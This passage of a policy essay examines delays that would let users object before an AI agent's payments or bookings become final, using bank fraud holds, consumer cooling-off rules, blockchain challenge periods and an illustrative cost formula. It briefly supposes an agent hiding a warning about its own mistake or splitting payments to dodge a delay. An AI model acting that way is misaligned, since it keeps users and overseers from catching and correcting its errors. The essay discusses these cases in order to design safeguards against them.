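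*PBC Officials Answer Press Questions on Notice of the PBC*, from the People's Bank of China, explains why the central bank relaxed the rule in 2019. When it introduced the delay, nearly half of the victims of phone and online fraud had sent their money from cash machines, and most of those had followed the criminal's directions through English menus without realising what they were doing. By 2019 few criminals still used the machines, and banks wanted to offer instant transfers again. A bank could now skip the delay, and with it the customer's time to object, if the screen showed part of the payee's name, the account number and the amount before the customer approved the transfer, and stated in Chinese that the money would move immediately.

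The central bank says the delay effectively stopped frauds but gives no figures. The delay may have worked well at cash machines while pushing criminals towards other ways of getting paid. A delay that applied only to AI agents could likewise push users to give their agents ordinary passwords and hide that software was paying.

Singapore's major banks introduced a more selective hold on 15 October 2025. It applies to accounts with at least S$50,000 when more than half of the balance leaves within 24 hours (Association of Banks in Singapore, *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025*, 2025). If an agent sends S$20,000 from a S$60,000 account in the morning and S$15,000 in the evening, the evening transfer takes the total past half. The bank then rejects that transfer or holds it for 24 hours, and does the same with later transfers.

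The customer gets an immediate alert and can cancel a held payment. If she does nothing, the bank releases it. She can ask for an urgent release after verifying the payment. Regular bills are exempt. She can't opt out of the holds altogether, according to OCBC's *Safety and Security*. Fintech News Singapore reports complaints in the press about holds on genuine payments, including transfers to a customer's own account at another bank.

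The banks' association says security measures prevented S$78 million of scam losses in the first seven months of 2025. That figure can't include this hold, which hadn't started yet.

### Changing your mind after the purchase

EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Sellers often made this hard, with what K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) describes as opaque forms and inconsistent procedures. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal button. De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* describes a two-step process meant to make leaving a contract as easy as entering it.

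This works well if an agent orders the wrong coat, which the shop can resell once it's returned. It doesn't help with the hotel, because the right excludes accommodation for specific dates, which a hotel can't resell once those dates have passed. Mondaq accordingly lists certain hotel bookings among the exceptions to the button.

Few people seem to use cooling-off periods to cancel contracts. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) surveyed US businesses that must give customers time, typically three days, to cancel certain contracts. The survey covered 155 businesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014). More than two-thirds said customers never or almost never cancelled, and only five said they lost more than 10% of customers this way.

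How sellers told customers about the right appeared to matter. Among sellers that gave only a written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also told customers in person. The difference fits the obvious explanation that people don't read the paperwork, though Sovern didn't assign sellers to the two groups at random, and those that explain the right in person may differ in other ways.

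Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) estimates that about 8% of consumers in the Australian state had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years, based on telephone interviews with 1,500 people. This figure counts people, not purchases, so it doesn't conflict with the American survey. People rarely used the right for building work or retirement villages, because those contracts take a long time to negotiate and anyone with doubts had usually pulled out before signing.

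The rights may be valuable even if few buyers use them. Most buyers may have been happy with what they bought, and sellers may have behaved better because customers could cancel. Consumer Affairs Victoria thinks a cooling-off period helps most when the buyer had little time to think before signing and is likely to learn something new before the period ends. A purchase by an agent easily meets the first condition, since the user may have had no time to think at all. Whether she learns anything new depends on the problem. She could find the nightclub on a map the next morning, but if she can only discover the problem by hearing the noise, a 12-hour window weeks before her stay won't help.

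### Challenge periods on blockchains

Some blockchain systems use an objection window that doesn't depend on the customer paying attention. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain and posts the results to it. The main chain treats a result as correct unless someone proves it wrong during a challenge period, typically about a week. A person moving money back to the main chain has to wait until that period ends.

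One honest watcher with the right software can be enough to catch a false result. Challengers usually put down a deposit, which they lose if they are wrong, and this discourages people from blocking withdrawals without good reason. A customer who doesn't want to wait can get her money at once from a company that charges a fee and waits out the period in her place. Hotels could use a similar service, in which a finance company pays the hotel immediately and bears the risk that the guest objects.

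These watchers check only whether the computers followed the rules. A $180 payment for a noisy room would pass their check, because the agent did send $180 to that hotel.

### When waiting pays

A simple test compares the mistakes a delay would stop with what the delay costs. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × q × (1 − R) × L > C

Here p is the chance that the action is a mistake, q the chance that someone objects in time, L the loss from a mistake, R the share of that loss that people could recover later anyway, and C the loss from waiting.

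Suppose the agent makes 100 bookings like the $180 one, gets 5 wrong, and users catch 3 of the 5 during the delay. If users could recover none of the money later, the delay saves 3 × $180 = $540, or $5.40 per booking. This is the formula with p = 5%, q = 60% and R = 0. If users could recover 90% later, the delay saves only $0.54 per booking, because they would get most of the money back anyway.

Including the colleague's $120 loss raises the value of the delay by $3.60, to a total of $9. This assumes that the chance of a mistake is still 5%, that he couldn't recover the money later, that the hotel tells him, and that he is as likely to object as the user is. If nobody tells him, he can't object, so even a long delay doesn't help him.

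Waiting adds a cost to every booking, including the 95 that were fine. Say there is a 10% chance that the room goes overnight and the next best one costs $40 more, for an average cost of $4. Reading the message takes three minutes, worth $1 at $20 an hour. At a total cost of $5, waiting is barely worthwhile for the user alone, clearly worthwhile if the colleague gets a notice, and not worthwhile if 90% of the loss is recoverable. With a better agent that made mistakes on only 1% of bookings, the delay would save the user $1.08, less than it costs.

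All these numbers are invented, and q is probably the least reliable. The cooling-off surveys don't measure it, because they count cancellations among all buyers, not just those with a reason to cancel. But they make 60% look optimistic for an ordinary written notice. If q is 10%, the user's $5.40 falls to $0.90.

R is also easy to get wrong, because it depends on whose losses are counted. If the user wins a chargeback, she gets back her $180 and the hotel loses the same amount. Someone deciding only for the user would set R at 100% and never wait. If the hotel's loss counts too, R is zero, because the chargeback only moves the loss from her to the hotel. The difference can be large in practice. British banks reimbursed 65% of scam losses after October 2024, but the sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, according to Frontier Economics. With R at 16%, waiting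 on the $180 booking is worth about $4.54.

By this test, delaying every payment also makes little sense. UK Finance counted about one scam in every 10,188 instant payments in the UK in 2021. Holding a £200 payment would have saved about 2p on average, even if every victim had objected in time and none could have recovered anything later. If a bank can identify a group of payments in which one in 20 is a scam, holding a £200 payment from that group saves up to £10 on average.

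The same loss can hurt some users much more than others, and an average doesn't show this. Losing $180 might lead to an overdraft fee and a missed rent payment for one user but only mildly annoy another. L should include those further losses. Much the same concern led the Court in *Goldberg* to require a hearing before welfare benefits were cut off.

### Objections to waiting

Some actions are worthless if they come late. A share price can move in a second, and a popular hotel can sell its last room while the user sleeps. The best solution is to separate reserving something from paying for it. If the hotel offers a free 12-hour hold, the agent can take it and the user loses nothing by waiting. If it doesn't, she could choose in advance to give up some protection by authorising the agent to skip the delay for a last room below a certain price.

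Delays also leave sellers unsure whether they will be paid. Companies that responded to the FCA's consultation described a shop that sees no money, assumes the customer has cancelled and doesn't send the goods, only for the payment to arrive days later. They wanted banks to tell the company that had started the payment about any delay, but the regulator didn't require it. This should be easy to fix when an agent books a hotel room. The hotel could see "pending until 2 p.m. Tuesday" and decide whether to hold the room until then, which is much less trouble than waiting up to four days with no explanation.

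Some people will object in bad faith. A user might reserve a $180 room, spend the day looking for a cheaper one and then blame her agent. The Australian state of Victoria discourages this kind of behavior by charging for a change of mind. A buyer who cancels a used car purchase can lose A$100 or 1% of the price, whichever is greater, which is A$200 for a car priced at A$20,000. A small fee would suit agents' bookings too, as long as the provider paid it when the agent had plainly broken its instructions. The colleague shouldn't have to pay to keep his booking.

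In Sovern's American survey, more than four-fifths of the sellers who answered the question about costs said the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little. But their customers had to cancel purchases themselves. An agent could cancel every purchase that had become slightly cheaper elsewhere, and the cost to sellers might then be serious.

People may also ignore the notice, especially if it looks like all the others. "Your agent will pay $180 at 2 p.m. for a room above a nightclub" is much harder to dismiss than "Your agent has made a booking". Even good notices would be less effective if there were too many. One company told Frontier Economics that customers paying from their bank accounts sometimes had to go through six to 16 screens. The notice should also reach the user by a route the agent doesn't control, because an agent that manages the user's email might file away a warning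 about its own mistake.

Agents might also avoid a delay by splitting an action into smaller ones. Singapore's rule deals with this by adding up everything that leaves the account in 24 hours. It can't add up payments across accounts at different banks, though the agent's provider could.

Chains of different actions are harder to catch with a delay. In the hotel case, a delay on the payment alone would have started after the colleague had lost his booking. The agent should instead show the whole plan and wait before the first step that would be hard to undo. If it passes part of the job to another company's agent, the delay has to apply to that agent too.

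### Amount, reversibility or novelty

A delay could apply to large payments, to actions that are hard to reverse, or to anything the user hasn't done before. The three rules give quite different results:

| Action | Over $150 | Hard to reverse | New to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable $190 room at her usual hotel | Wait | Proceed | Proceed |
| Non-refundable $180 room at an unfamiliar hotel | Wait | Wait | Wait |
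| Monthly $900 rent by bank transfer | Wait | Wait | Proceed |
| Cancelling the colleague's booking | Proceed | Wait | Wait |

A threshold based on amount is the easiest rule to understand and enforce, but it depends only on L. It would let the agent cancel the colleague's booking immediately because the cancellation costs the user nothing. It can also miss many small frauds. In UK Finance's figures for seven firms in 2021, purchase scams under £300 made up 45% of all scam cases. According to Frontier Economics, some British banks have moved from simple thresholds to rules also based on the type of scam and the customer's risk.

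A rule that delays actions that are hard to reverse addresses R directly and applies to the cancellation. But the attempt to sort agents' tools into reversibility classes showed that people disagree about which actions can be undone. Many routine payments, such as rent, are also hard to reverse, and delaying the rent every month would annoy the user and might make her late.

Novelty is a rough guide to how likely a payment is to be a mistake, since a first payment to an unknown seller is riskier than the twentieth payment to a landlord. But adding checks to first payments can lose honest sellers business. One company told Frontier Economics that the share of customers completing a payment fell by about 10 percentage points after a bank made them use a card reader when paying a merchant for the first time. An agent whose job is to search for new hotels would also trigger a novelty rule constantly.

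Reversibility seems the best first test of whether an agent should wait, because waiting is pointless if everyone affected can easily undo the action. The agent can then also skip the wait for actions that involve small amounts or are familiar. Shi and DiFranzo would add uncertainty and effects on other people to the reasons for stopping an agent. An effect on somebody else should override the exemptions, so a cancellation that costs the user nothing should still wait if it could cost her colleague $120.

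### Who should impose the delay

The agent's provider is in the best position to delay ordinary purchases. It has the user's instructions, it can see when the agent is guessing, and it can hold the purchase before a seller or bank is involved. The delay has to be built into software that the AI model can't switch off. Providers compete on speed, so some may offer very short delays, particularly if they don't have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

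A bank is a useful backup because it can stop a payment even if the agent is faulty or a criminal has taken it over. It can see several agents spending from the same account, but it usually can't see what the user asked for. The UK's power to hold payments covers suspected dishonesty, so honest mistakes would need a separate arrangement. British customers can already schedule a transfer for a later date and cancel it until the end of the business day before it is due. A user could have her agent schedule every large transfer this way, which would give her time to object without any new law.

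The hotel can protect the colleague better than the bank or the provider can, because it can contact him and controls the room. It could email him, keep the booking for a few hours and release it if he doesn't object. The hotel couldn't resell the room during those hours, so it should do this only when the request seems to come from someone other than the guest. Here the shared account hid this, so the travel company would have to record which user's agent had sent the request.

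### Testing a delay

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an objection window reduces harm from AI agents. The closest evidence does not test a delay. Waghmare and Sufi only replayed recorded runs, so nobody could refuse an action. Of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo reviewed, only six clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop the agent.

A provider could run the experiment fairly easily by randomly giving users a delay of zero, one or 12 hours on non-refundable bookings, then recording how many mistakes users stopped and how many good rooms they lost. With 2,000 bookings in each group and a 5% error rate, each group would have about 100 mistakes. Users would stop about 60 of them if q were 60%, but only 10 if it were 10%, so even a trial of this size could distinguish the two.

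As with appeals, the provider would have to check the bookings nobody complained about. It could also send volunteers occasional fake bookings with deliberate errors, which would never become final, and see how many of the errors they noticed. Hotels would need to take part too, because only they could show whether people like the colleague receive the notice and answer it before their rooms are gone.
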